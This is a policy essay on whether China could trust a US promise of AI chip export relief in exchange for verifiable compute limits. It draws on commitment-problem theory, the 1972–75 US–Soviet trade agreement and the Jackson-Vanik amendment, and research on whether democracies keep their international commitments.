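# Can Beijing Trust a US Promise to Relax AI Chip Controls?

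## What Beijing would have to trust in a chips-for-limits deal

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. Developers train and run large AI models on many thousands of these chips, and American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design the leading ones. The rules therefore give Washington some influence over how much AI computing power ("compute") China can assemble.

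Several researchers have suggested trading on that position. In a chips-for-limits deal, Washington would grant chip relief, meaning any step that lets China buy or use AI chips, or the means to make them, where US rules would otherwise block it. In return, China would accept compute limits, meaning agreed ceilings, which the other side could check, on the AI computing power it may build or use. The deal is still only a proposal, and the two governments have so far agreed to less. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that in September 2026 they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that the two presidents met in Shenzhen two months later and agreed that humans should stay in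 charge of military AI.

### Who has proposed it

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) contains the closest published wording to a chips-for-limits deal. It proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries would sign a verifiable commitment to safe and secure chip practices, and those that comply "are then permitted to accumulate large amounts of compute" by buying the best chips. Existing export controls would restrict a country's access to those chips until it complied.

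*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a similar structure. Member states would regulate their most capable AI systems, share the benefits and coordinate export controls against outsiders. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe builds the scheme around the US and its democratic allies and leaves open whether China could join.

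Neither text contains a ceiling on compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes one, to be adopted by a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would cap the total number of arithmetic operations in an AI training run and verify the caps by tracking chips and checking their use. Combining these caps with Belfield's access clause gives roughly the chips-for-limits deal.

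Some of the verification tools are fairly ordinary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a registry in which data center operators record the chips they own and where they keep them. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) looked for methods the US could put in place within about a year to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. They focused on export enforcement, but they add that the same methods could help monitor future AI agreements.

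Others want limits on AI development without the chip relief. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed in September 2026 that the US seek coordination with China on AI safety. In a follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) restated that step as coordination "while also holding the line on export controls". China's commerce ministry attacked the September essay, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) recognize that China will not sign a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want Washington to be ready to threaten to throttle trade until Beijing agrees to a mutual deal. That may well get Beijing to negotiate, but it also makes it more important that Beijing believe the throttling would stop once it agreed.

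### What the controls restrict

The October 2022 rule required a license to export the most capable AI chips to China and restricted chipmaking equipment. It also changed the aim of US policy. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) recounts that Washington had generally tried until then to stay one or two generations ahead in key technologies. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced that the US would now "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in some of them, including advanced chips.

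BIS uses a score called total processing performance to decide which chips need a license. The score is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying by length puts both on one scale. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 8,000, as does one that performs 500 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The main threshold is 4,800. The score doesn't include memory speed, which matters a lot for running a trained model, so two chips with the same score can differ in usefulness.

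The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it both scored above the threshold and exchanged data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the data links and kept selling to China. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange test and added one for performance relative to chip area. Phillips-Robins and Tan think the Chinese developer DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on chips that arrived before this change took effect. BIS tightened the rules again in December 2024, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

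Three Nvidia products come up constantly in the argument over relief:

- The H20 is a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with the Biden-era rules, though Washington banned it anyway in April 2025, as Computing's *Nvidia, AMD strike deal to pay 15% of China chip sales* records. It is better suited to running models than to training them.
- The H200 belongs to the same generation at close to full strength. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, puts it at nearly six times the power of the H20. Phillips-Robins and Tan give it about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C, China's best chip in their comparison, and 50% more memory bandwidth.
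- Blackwell is the generation after that. Officials in the Trump administration cite it when they defend H200 sales, on the ground that China would be getting last-generation hardware. Many of the world's largest AI supercomputers still run on H200s, however.

Nobody has said what would end the US chip controls. Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) points out that neither the Biden nor the Trump administration ever explained convincingly how secure a lead would be enough to relax them. "As large of a lead as possible" is not a condition that China could meet. A chips-for-limits deal would have to replace the policy of denying China chips with one that made access conditional, and Beijing would have to believe that the policy had really changed.

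### Why a promise to stop is hard to believe

Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side expects the other to have reason to break it later. The economist Thomas Schelling made the basic point about threats in the 1960s. For a gunman's threat of "one more step and I shoot" to work, the victim must believe both that he will shoot if she moves and that he won't if she stands still. If she expects to be shot either way, she has no reason to stand still.

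James Fearon made commitment problems a standard part of the theory of war. In a 1995 article, he identified them as one of the main reasons states fight when almost any settlement would spare them the losses of war. No court or police force can enforce agreements between states, so a government weighing a bargain has to ask what the other government will want to do next year, whatever it sincerely intends today. Robert Powell argued in 2006 that large, fast shifts in power make this problem so dangerous, because a state about to become stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength.

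A chip deal could produce such a shift by itself. While American chips flow, Chinese companies have less reason to order from Huawei, so Huawei earns less and gains less experience. A cutoff would then hurt China more in the fourth year than in the first. By complying, Beijing would give Washington a stronger threat, which Washington could use to seek other concessions.

Reid Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University, set out a theory of the coercer's side of this problem in an article, *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024), and then in a book, *The Art of Coercion* (2025). In the book's introduction, he defines the assurance dilemma, in which the actions a coercer takes to make its threat more believable also make its promise not to punish less believable. The coercer needs both to be credible at once. For example, a law that is hard to repeal makes a threat of lasting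 restrictions convincing but a promise to lift them unconvincing.

Pauly thinks scholars have relied too heavily on the assumption that a coercer's promise to stop punishing is automatically credible. The reasoning is that punishment also hurts the coercer, so it should have no reason to continue once it gets what it wants. This seems especially doubtful for chips. Revoking licenses does cost Nvidia revenue, but for anyone in Washington who wants the largest possible lead over China, blocking chips is the goal, and China's compliance with some other demand does not remove the reason for it.

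Pauly gives three reasons why targets fear punishment even if they comply, and all of them carry over.

A coercing state may have several demands, so meeting one may not end the pressure. In the 1980s the US wanted South Africa to give up its nuclear weapons program and end apartheid. South Africa's leaders concluded that yielding on the nuclear issue would not bring relief from sanctions. The Reagan administration tried to separate the two issues until Congress passed comprehensive sanctions over apartheid. Washington likewise has demands of Beijing on trade and Taiwan that are unrelated to compute limits.

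There may also be several coercers. A president can promise relief that Congress, or the next president, opposes.

Complying would also give away information. To prove it was under a ceiling, China would have to declare its data centers and chips, including any that were smuggled in. Those declarations would help American officials draft the next round of restrictions.

A deal is still possible. Pauly stresses that assurances need not be perfect, because targets accept some risk of betrayal to avoid something worse. Libya's Muammar Qaddafi suspected throughout that the US and Britain meant to disarm him and attack anyway, but he gave up his nuclear program in 2003 after the two governments worked hard to reassure him. Eight years later, American and British airpower helped to topple him. Chinese officials can conclude from this that imperfect assurances are enough to make a deal, or that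 relying on them is dangerous.

China is also much stronger than the countries in Pauly's four main cases (South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran), which probably makes a US promise more credible. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that the credibility of assurances depends on power and a reputation for restraint. As a coercer's power over its target grows, its threats become more believable and its promises less so. China can retaliate in ways Libya could not, which gives Washington a reason to keep its word. But the US starts with a poor reputation for restraint. Pauly counted threats and assurances in the US National Security Strategy documents published since 1987 and found, on average, thirteen times as many threats as assurances.

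### How sure Beijing would have to be

A small invented example shows how much confidence the deal demands. Suppose that each year the deal survives, Beijing gains g = 4, in arbitrary units. This is the value of the chips minus the cost of living under the limits, compared with having no deal. If Washington withdraws the relief, Beijing loses L = 12, because its own chip industry has fallen behind in the meantime. Let p be the chance that the deal survives any given year. The deal pays on average only if

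p × g ≥ (1 − p) × L, which rearranges to p ≥ L / (g + L).

With these numbers the break-even point is 12/16, or 75%. Planning for a longer deal does not change it, because each year that begins with the deal still in force offers the same gamble. A deal that is a bad bet for one year is therefore also a bad bet for ten.

If a deal has a 75% chance of surviving each year, it has about a 32% chance of lasting a four-year presidential term and a 10% chance of lasting two. So Beijing could rationally sign a deal that it expected to collapse before the next inauguration, provided it gained enough from the years the deal lasted. A Chinese planner who wanted an even chance of four full years would need p to be about 84%.

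The least realistic assumption is that L, the damage from a cutoff, stays fixed. If L grows as Chinese chipmakers lose ground, the break-even point rises too, reaching 83% at L = 20. Reducing L or raising g lowers it.

Nobody knows the real values, but recent projections give a rough idea of them. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on December 2, 2026, compares the compute installed in the US with the total available to Chinese firms under two American policies. In one, Washington lets Chinese firms rent American compute through US cloud companies. In the other, it enforces tight controls on chips and remote access.

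| US policy | US lead in 2030 if China's chip production disappoints | US lead in 2030 if it scales up well |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional access | 5 times | 3 times |
| Tight controls | 17 times | 5 times |

China ends up at the same distance with relief and a weak chip industry as with no relief and a strong one. The worst cell is the 17, where China has neither relief nor a strong chip industry. Beijing would be heading toward it if it took the relief, let its own industry weaken and then lost the relief. Rhodium's scenarios describe steady policies rather than a broken deal, so they are only a loose guide to L, but they suggest why Beijing might treat domestic chips as insurance.

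Washington has the same problem with Beijing's promise. O'Keefe warns that a state could take the shared chips and then break the agreement.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Would Washington keep the promise? This is a question about American law and politics, and it concerns the true value of p.

Whether Beijing signs depends on how likely Chinese officials think the US is to keep its promise. If the true probability is 90% and they think it is 60%, they turn down a deal that would have served them well. If they overestimate the probability instead, they sign and probably regret it. Evidence that the US has broken promises before bears on both the true probability and Beijing's estimate, but not equally, because an old reversal can weigh heavily in Beijing even if the law behind it has since changed.

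The value of g depends on whether Beijing still wants the chips, and if g is zero, no assurance short of certainty is good enough. The evidence is mixed. When Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales, The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argued that China "doesn't even want them". Yet by April 2026 Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million, according to Phillips-Robins and Tan. Companies that need compute this year can easily disagree with a government that wants an independent chip industry, and Rhodium Group describes the government as trying to forgo American chips to become self-reliant.

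Beijing's reluctance to buy is also ambiguous evidence. It could mean that Beijing has settled on self-reliance whatever Washington offers, or equally that it wants the chips but expects to lose access to them again. In the second case, a more believable promise would change its mind.

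## 1972–1975: Congress adds conditions to the US–Soviet trade agreement

In October 1972 the Nixon administration promised to charge ordinary tariffs on Soviet goods. The United States had still not done so in January 1975, when Moscow gave up on the agreement. The White House had wanted to keep the promise throughout, but it needed a vote in Congress. Congress attached a condition on emigration that Soviet leaders refused, and capped the government credit that the White House had been supplying on its own authority. This is an unusually clear case of Pauly's problem of several coercers.

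### What each side promised

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed at a Moscow summit in May 1972 to expand trade. On October 18 their governments signed two linked agreements, which the Senate Finance Committee reprinted in *Background Materials Relating to the United States-Soviet Union Commercial Agreements* (1974).

In the trade agreement, each side granted the other most-favored-nation (MFN) treatment for three years. This meant that the US would charge Soviet goods the same tariff rates as goods from almost every non-communist country, instead of the much higher rates they faced. The committee's staff estimated that MFN would cut the price of a bottle of Russian vodka in the US from about $8.50 to $6.50.

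In the other agreement, Moscow promised to pay at least $722 million for Lend-Lease, the American wartime aid program. The two governments had argued about the program's leftover civilian goods since 1945. The payment schedule protected Moscow if it never received MFN tariffs. It owed only $48 million unconditionally, in three installments ending in July 1975. The other $674 million would come due only after Washington sent formal notice that MFN was in force.

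Moscow also expected credit, which Nixon could authorize on his own. On the day of the signing, he issued a finding that lending to the Soviet Union was in the national interest. This allowed the Export-Import Bank, a government lender that finances foreign purchases of American goods, to start making loans. By the end of February 1974 it had approved $248.5 million, more than half of it after the House of Representatives had voted to bar such loans.

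The bank's Soviet loans relied on a presidential finding, which left them open to legal challenge. In early 1974 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, advised a senator that Nixon should have made a separate finding for each loan. The bank stopped processing new Soviet loans on March 11 and resumed within weeks, after the attorney general disagreed with that advice.

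### The two amendments

In August 1972 Moscow began charging citizens who wanted to emigrate for their education, sometimes tens of thousands of dollars. Most of those affected were Jews hoping to leave for Israel or the United States. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded with a bill to deny trade benefits to communist countries that restricted emigration. They introduced it in early October (Pregelj 2005, *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment*), so both governments knew about the bill when they signed the trade agreement.

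Moscow soon stopped collecting the fee, but the campaign in Congress continued, now over emigration in general. JTA, a Jewish news agency, reported in *U.S.-Soviet Loans Signed* that support in the Senate had reached 76 of 100 members. That was more than enough to override a veto. The measure became section 402 of the Trade Act of 1974. The administration badly wanted the act because it needed authority to negotiate tariffs with some hundred other countries.

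Section 402 denies MFN status, government credit and trade agreements to a communist country that blocks emigration or charges more than a nominal fee for it. A president can restore the benefits by reporting to Congress that the country complies fully, and repeating the finding every six months. Alternatively, he can waive the requirement if he reports that a waiver will substantially promote free emigration and that the country has given assurances about its future emigration practices. The first waiver authority lasted 18 months, and each renewal lasts a year. Under the original law, a vote in either chamber could cancel a renewal.

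Senator Adlai Stevenson III of Illinois sponsored the second amendment, which attracted less attention. The *Export-Import Bank Amendments of 1974* limited new loans and guarantees for exports to the Soviet Union to a total of $300 million. At most $40 million of this could support exploration for oil, gas and coal, and none could support production. A president could raise the limit only if both chambers of Congress approved.

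The $300 million ceiling was meant to last about four years, so it allowed roughly $75 million a year. The bank had been lending about $180 million a year under Nixon's finding. Moscow had hoped for far more. JTA's *Soviet Government Cancels Trade Agreement with the U.S* (1975) puts the amount at $8 billion for Siberian oil and gas, and an encyclopedia article, *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*, puts it at up to $40 billion. The ceiling was under 4% of even the lower estimate.

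### The letters of October 1974

The waiver came out of a compromise between Jackson and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, which they recorded in an exchange of letters on October 18, 1974. The Office of Senator Henry M. Jackson released the letters as *Letters of Agreement on Trade and Emigration Amendment for Signature* (1974).

Kissinger wrote that Moscow had promised not to punish people for applying to emigrate or put unreasonable obstacles in their way, and to keep the education fee suspended. His letter gave no figure for emigration, only an American "assumption" that it would rise from its 1973 level to match the number of applicants.

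Jackson wrote in his reply that he would treat 60,000 visas a year as "a minimum standard of initial compliance", and that he understood the president would do the same. Within days the White House press secretary corrected him, saying that Kissinger's letter contained everything Moscow had promised to do and that the president had agreed only to consider Jackson's guidelines. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library keeps the press secretary's statement with *Anticipated Questions and Answers at Presidential Signing of the Trade Bill*.

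Jackson had not checked the number with Moscow. "We purposely avoided negotiating with the Russians," he said, according to JTA's *First Effects on USSR Emigration Not Expected to Be Felt*. He thought negotiating with them was the administration's job.

Kissinger met Brezhnev in the Kremlin six days after the exchange. In the White House's record, *Kissinger/Brezhnev Talks in Moscow* (1974), Brezhnev complains that the two sides had settled MFN two and a half years earlier and that Washington was now offering it as an 18-month favor. He hit the table as he refused the "gift". He then cited interior ministry figures showing that about 14,000 people wanted to leave and another 1,815 applications were pending. "Where am I to get those applicants?" he asked of Jackson's 60,000. Jackson claimed a backlog of more than 130,000. The two men were probably counting different things, since fear of reprisal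 kept many people from applying, but no one had agreed on which count to use.

Kissinger told Brezhnev he was angry that so much of this was true. On October 26 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, gave Kissinger a letter denying that Moscow had made any commitments on emigration and saying that the number of people wishing to leave was tending to fall. Kissinger kept the letter to himself. In early December he warned the Senate Finance Committee that Moscow would repudiate any claim of a formal agreement, but he did not mention that Gromyko had already gone further in writing. Five days after the Senate passed the trade bill, the Soviet news agency TASS published the letter, as JTA reported in *Gromyko Repudiates Letter of Understanding Between Kissinger and Jackson on Soviet Emigration*.

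The vagueness had let Kissinger tell each side something it could accept, but it also left open what Moscow had to do to keep its tariff status and who would judge whether it had done so. JTA's *Rift Healed Between Kissinger, Senators on Trade, Emigration* describes the second question, whether the administration or Congress would be the final judge, as an "acid test" that negotiators had still not settled. Compute limits would at least be specific numbers in an agreement both governments had signed. But a Congress that distrusted the president's judgment of Chinese compliance could still set its own standard.

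### Moscow's refusal

President Ford, who had succeeded Nixon in August 1974, signed the Trade Act on January 3, 1975, and the credit ceiling became law the next day. On January 14 Kissinger announced that Moscow would not bring the 1972 agreement into force. According to the American statement, now in the Ford Library, the Soviet government objected that the new law contradicted the unconditional terms of 1972 and interfered in its domestic affairs.

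According to the same statement, the administration had hoped to reconcile the three-year agreement with the 18-month waiver by writing into the formal notes that the three years were "subject to continued legal authority to carry out our obligations". The US would have promised three years of normal tariffs only for as long as Congress allowed them. Any president who offers China several years of chip relief without a new law will be making a promise with the same condition, even if it is unwritten.

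### Which amendment did more damage

Participants disagreed from the start. In their official explanation, the Soviets cited the emigration condition and did not mention money. Brezhnev's anger in October and Gromyko's letter had also been about most-favored-nation (MFN) status.

Kissinger put more weight on the credit ceiling, which he called "undoubtedly an important factor" when he announced the refusal. He suggested that Moscow had weighed what it would gain from trade against the intrusion into its affairs. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, had pressed him about the ceiling a month before. In his *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger* (1974), Dobrynin wrote that he called $75 million a year "next to nothing" between two such large countries and complained that the law was now worse for Moscow than in 1972, when it could at least borrow without special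 conditions.

According to Dobrynin, Kissinger said he had not known how bad the credit bill was, shouted at an aide over the phone, and then admitted that the administration had concentrated on Jackson and neglected the credit bill. Dobrynin was skeptical, and he had some reason to be. JTA's *Ex-Im Bank Loans to USSR Face Several Hurdles*, written while the Senate was still fighting over the ceiling, reports that Kissinger had asked for a free hand on Soviet loans.

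Jackson's side seems to have thought the money mattered too. Kissinger told Dobrynin on January 15 that Jackson had sent an aide to propose raising the ceiling from $300 million to $1 billion. Kissinger had replied that this might not be enough while the rest of the legislation stayed unchanged. Dobrynin notes in his *Record of a Conversation with Vice President of the United States* (1975) that he confirmed this.

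Romania offers a rough test because it came under the same emigration law but not the $300 million ceiling, which applied only to the Soviet Union. Romania accepted a waiver in April 1975, and Hungary followed in 1978. Evidently a communist government could accept the condition if the benefits were good enough. Romania was a much smaller country with less pride at stake, so this doesn't prove that Moscow would have accepted too. The most plausible explanation is still Kissinger's, that Jackson–Vanik made the deal politically harder for Moscow to accept and Stevenson removed most of what Moscow would have gained from it.

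Détente, the easing of tension between the two powers, may have been failing anyway. At the October meeting, Brezhnev's grievances included American diplomacy in the Middle East, canceled grain contracts and slow talks on European security. An unnamed senator told JTA in January that a quarrel inside the Kremlin might explain the refusal. But Ford and Brezhnev had met at Vladivostok in November and agreed on the outline of an arms treaty. According to Dobrynin's January record, both governments were still planning that treaty and a Brezhnev visit to Washington. The State Department's historians write in the introduction to their volume on these years that Congress, and Jackson in particular, frequently limited Kissinger's room to steer détente. This evidence suggests that the trade deal failed while much of the rest of détente was still progressing. However, the visit never took place, and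 the Senate never ratified the treaty.

### Emigration before and after

By the usual counts, Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union fell from roughly 35,000 in 1973 to about 21,000 in 1974 and about 13,000 in 1975. Much of the drop came while the bill was still in Congress, so the law can't have caused that part, although the public fight over it may have.

The administration did not press Moscow for a quick recovery in emigration. In Dobrynin's January record of a private lunch, Kissinger and Vice President Nelson Rockefeller advise Moscow not to increase emigration for the time being, because a rise would encourage the opponents of détente. They wanted Congress to see that its condition had failed. This Soviet account calls for some caution, but the president's officials did have a reason to prefer that Moscow not comply with Congress's demand.

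The numbers later rose to about 51,000 in 1979, fell below 1,000 in 1986 and reached 213,042 in 1990. The encyclopedia article on the amendment links the peaks to periods when Moscow wanted trade benefits. That fits the late 1970s reasonably well, but by 1990 Mikhail Gorbachev was loosening controls across Soviet society, so it's hard to say how much of the emigration the amendment explains.

### A condition that outlived its purpose

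The Soviet Union received its first waiver in December 1990. Congress approved a new trade agreement in November 1991 (White House, *Agreement on Trade Relations Between the United States and Russia*, 1992), a month before the Soviet Union dissolved. Russia inherited both the tariff status and the condition.

In September 1994 President Clinton found Russia in full compliance. The finding only suspended the restriction, and the president had to keep renewing the finding, although by the amendment's logic Russia's compliance should have ended the restriction. Congress could have removed Russia from the law, as it did Hungary and Bulgaria, but for years it did not. *Reassessing Jackson-Vanik Amendment*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the reasons for the delay as unrelated to the amendment's original intent.

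Congress stopped applying the amendment to Russia in December 2012, 18 years after the finding of compliance and four months after Russia joined the World Trade Organization. The same law created new sanctions on Russian officials for human rights abuses. In April 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Congress suspended Russia's normal tariff status.

China's own experience with this amendment partly supports the opposite conclusion. China received a waiver in October 1979 and depended on yearly renewal until it gained permanent status in January 2002. After the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, members of Congress tried to cancel the waiver every year, starting in 1990, but every attempt failed. According to Pregelj, they cited grievances unrelated to emigration, including forced labor, the trade deficit, weapons sales and the exchange rate. The House voted to cancel the waiver in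 1990, 1991 and 1992. Congress also passed two bills in 1992 to restrict China's status, but the president vetoed both.

Beijing has seen US tariff relief last for 22 years even though it came up for cancellation every year. The rules helped it last, because from 1990 Congress could cancel a waiver only by passing a joint resolution of disapproval, which needs both chambers and which a president can veto. In the 1990s China therefore kept normal tariffs unless Congress acted, usually with the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, whereas in 1972 Nixon had needed Congress to act before Moscow could get them.

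### How far the comparison reaches chips

A chip license is more like the Export-Import Bank's loans than the promised MFN tariff status. The Commerce Department can issue a license without a vote in Congress, so a president could start delivering chip relief at once, as Nixon did with credit. Beijing therefore has less reason to worry that the US would fail to deliver at all, as happened with MFN status.

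The loans are a less reassuring precedent. They also needed no congressional vote, and Congress took 26 months to cap them. Bills introduced in 2026 would restrict chip licenses in a similar way. A veto can protect relief only while the president is willing to use it and more than a third of one chamber supports him. Dobrynin reminded Kissinger that Nixon had promised to veto discriminatory trade legislation, but Nixon had left office by the time Congress passed the trade and loan bills, and Ford signed both.

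The text of the 1972 agreement would not have protected chip sales either, because two of its clauses cover chip controls. Article 2 required trade to follow each country's "then current" laws on export control and financing, and Article 8 left both governments free to act for their security.

The largest difference between the two cases is that Moscow had less to lose than Beijing would. The Lend-Lease schedule protected Moscow from most of the risk by deferring the bulk of its payments until the United States lowered its tariffs, so only $36 million had fallen due when Moscow withdrew from the trade agreement. Moscow could also keep the equipment it had already bought on American credit, and Brezhnev could point to dozens more contracts with Europe and Japan than with the United States. Chinese AI developers have no comparable second source for the best chips, and Beijing could not take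 back what it had disclosed about its data centers.

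## Since the 1990s: research on whether democracies keep their promises

The 1972 trade agreement was only one case, and a different set of senators might have let it through. Since the 1990s, political scientists have studied large collections of agreements to see whether democracies keep their international promises better or worse than other governments do. The statistical evidence leans toward better. But most of it concerns promises to help an ally, and hardly any concerns promises to stop hurting a rival, which is the kind Beijing would be relying on.

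### Why democratic promises might be worth more

James Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) models a crisis as a waiting contest in which each leader decides at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down loses support at home, and this "audience cost" grows as the public confrontation goes on. A leader who keeps escalating is therefore probably not bluffing, because a bluffer would want to back down early, before losing much support. Fearon suggests that democratic leaders face larger audience costs, which would make their signals easier to believe.

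His model was about threats, but the same logic might apply to promises. Suppose a president has publicly promised chip relief. Let b be what he would gain by breaking the promise, a what he would lose at home, and r what Chinese retaliation would cost him. He keeps the promise as long as

a + r ≥ b.

The case for democratic reliability is mostly a claim that a is large.

In *Democratic Commitments* (2000), Lisa Martin argued that involving a legislature also makes a deal more credible, even if it slows the negotiations. Legislators who had no part in a deal can still refuse to approve the money or laws it depends on. If they take part from the start, the executive learns early what they will accept, and the foreign government can see them commit. Martin also found little support for the common belief that presidents use executive agreements, which don't need a two-thirds vote in the Senate,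 to get around hostile senators. The Soviet deal fits her argument well. Nixon promised lower tariffs that only Congress could deliver, and Moscow had Jackson's bill as a warning but no congressional vote in favor to rely on.

Charles Lipson added in *Reliable Partners* (2003) that democracies argue in public, so foreigners can read the hearings and the opposition's speeches and judge how reliable a promise is. Chinese officials can follow nearly every quarrel in Washington over chip controls. But openness mainly improves Beijing's estimate of p, the chance that the deal survives a given year. If the quarrels show that half of Congress opposes the deal, openness makes the promise less credible.

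Kenneth Schultz and Barry Weingast argued in an article the same year that Britain borrowed more than France during their eighteenth-century rivalry because Parliament represented people who had lent to the state and could punish a government that defaulted. This is a narrower claim than "democracies keep promises", because it makes a promise credible only when the people who would lose from a breach have political power over the government that made it. China's AI companies have no such power in Washington. Nvidia has some, but it also has other customers, which would limit its losses from a breach.

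### Why elections might make them worth less

The opposing worry dates back at least to Alexis de Tocqueville, who thought that frequent changes in leaders and public opinion made democracies bad at foreign policy. Brett Ashley Leeds, a political scientist at Rice University, recalls his view in the university's *New Rice book*.

In *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004) used this worry to challenge the research on alliances. They accepted that democracies' alliances last longer but denied that this makes democracies more reliable, since an alliance can last for decades without being tested. An ally needs its partner to help when a war starts, and they found democracies less likely to do so. They argued that this is because elections replace leaders and majorities shift.

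Majorities can shift even when nobody changes their mind. Imagine a Congress with three equal blocs and three possible chip policies:

- Free traders want open sales most, then a chips-for-limits deal, then a ban.
- Arms controllers want the deal most, then a ban, then open sales.
- Hawks want a ban most, then open sales, which they could at least cut off at will, and like the deal least because it ties American hands.

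The deal beats a ban by two blocs to one. Open sales beat the deal, and a ban beats open sales, by the same margin. So a majority always prefers some other policy to the one in force, and which policy survives depends on who controls which proposals reach a vote. Real legislatures have committees, party leaders and vetoes that slow this cycle a lot. Still, a vote for the deal in one year is weaker evidence about the next year's vote than it looks.

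### What governments actually did

Leeds had already tested a version of the optimistic argument in 1999. She reasoned that democratic leaders are better at binding themselves but worse at adjusting when circumstances change, so two governments of the same type should find it easier to cooperate than a democracy and an autocracy. She compared cooperation between pairs of countries from 1953 to 1978, and the results broadly supported her, with mixed pairs cooperating less. The United States and China are a mixed pair. But many mixed pairs in those years were on opposite sides of the Cold War, so hostility could explain the result as well as an inability to commit.

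A later study, *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel 2009), came closer to addressing what happens after an election. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel collected data on leaders who came to power with support from different groups than their predecessors had, such as a Labour prime minister who replaces a Conservative. They then looked at bilateral alliances between 1919 and 2001. Such a change made nondemocracies more likely to end an alliance before its scheduled date, but they found no effect in democracies.

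*Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes, 2022) extended this research to UN General Assembly votes, economic sanctions and trade. In a 2023 interview, *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*, Michaela Mattes says the data cover every country with more than 500,000 people from 1919 to 2018. Democracies were at least as stable as nondemocracies, and often more stable, in alliances, UN votes and sanctions. The exception was trade, where democracies also tended to change policy when a leader with different supporters took over.

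Chip relief could count as trade policy or as the lifting of a sanction, and neither reading offers Beijing much reassurance. If it is trade policy, it falls under the exception. If it is the lifting of a sanction, Mattes calls the US "a very stable sanctioner", but that stability lies in keeping restrictions on. New American presidents with different supporters were not noticeably quicker to end sanctions. The researchers measured only when sanctions ended, not how often a government lifted a sanction and then reimposed it.

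Mattes gives examples of American institutions holding a president back. Congress voted overwhelmingly in support of NATO when Donald Trump was attacking it, and it stopped him from removing sanctions on Russia. The checks that make the United States a dependable ally may also make it a poor partner for a country that wants restrictions lifted.

There are other reasons not to read these results as an estimate of p.

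Governments mostly enter alliances they expect to honor. Democratic leaders also tend to write narrower obligations, perhaps because they expect worse consequences for violating them. These choices could make democracies look more reliable than they are. Suppose that every government keeps 90% of its easy promises and 40% of its hard ones. If democracies make 90 easy promises and 10 hard ones, they keep 85 out of 100. If autocracies make 50 of each, they keep 65. Democracies look 20 percentage points more reliable, although both keep the same kind of promise at the same rate. A promise to let a rival buy technology that many in Washington want to withhold is a hard one, so the relevant rate in this example would be 40%.

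Beijing also needs to know how reliable the United States is, rather than how it compares with autocracies. A country "at least as stable as nondemocracies" could keep nine promises in ten or five in ten. Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara Mitchell did estimate an absolute rate in 2000, finding that allies honored their specific commitments about three-quarters of the time in wars between 1816 and 1944. That is a rate per war for alliances of all kinds, so it can't be used as a yearly p. In 2003 Leeds found that democracies were less likely than other states to violate their alliances in wartime, and that major powers were more likely to. The United States is both a democracy and a major power, so these findings point in opposite directions.

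The research on supporters also looks for change when one leader replaces another, so it explains little about a president who reverses himself. No election came between the H20 ban of April 2025 and Trump's announcement that December that he would allow H200 sales. In 2023 Mattes expected "quite a bit of continuity on China" whoever won the next election, because China would remain the main challenger. The rivalry continued, but chip policy still swung widely.

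### Whether voters would punish a broken promise

If a is large, surveys should show it. Michael Tomz published the best-known test in 2007. He asked more than 1,000 American adults about an imaginary crisis in which one country invades another. Some read that the president stayed out from the beginning, and others read that he threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing. The invasion succeeded in both versions, but disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher when he had made the threat. Because Tomz assigned the versions at random, the threat must explain the gap.

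In an experiment like this, every respondent hears about the broken word, but real voters may not. The experiment also can't show that presidents fear the reaction. Researchers who looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 found hardly any. Leaders avoided threats that would have clearly committed them, and the public cared more about the policy itself than about consistency. Earlier statistics had seemed to show that democracies' threats worked better, but Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser pointed out in 2012 that many of the disputes in those datasets contained no real threat demanding that the other side do something. When they used data limited to such threats, the democratic advantage disappeared.

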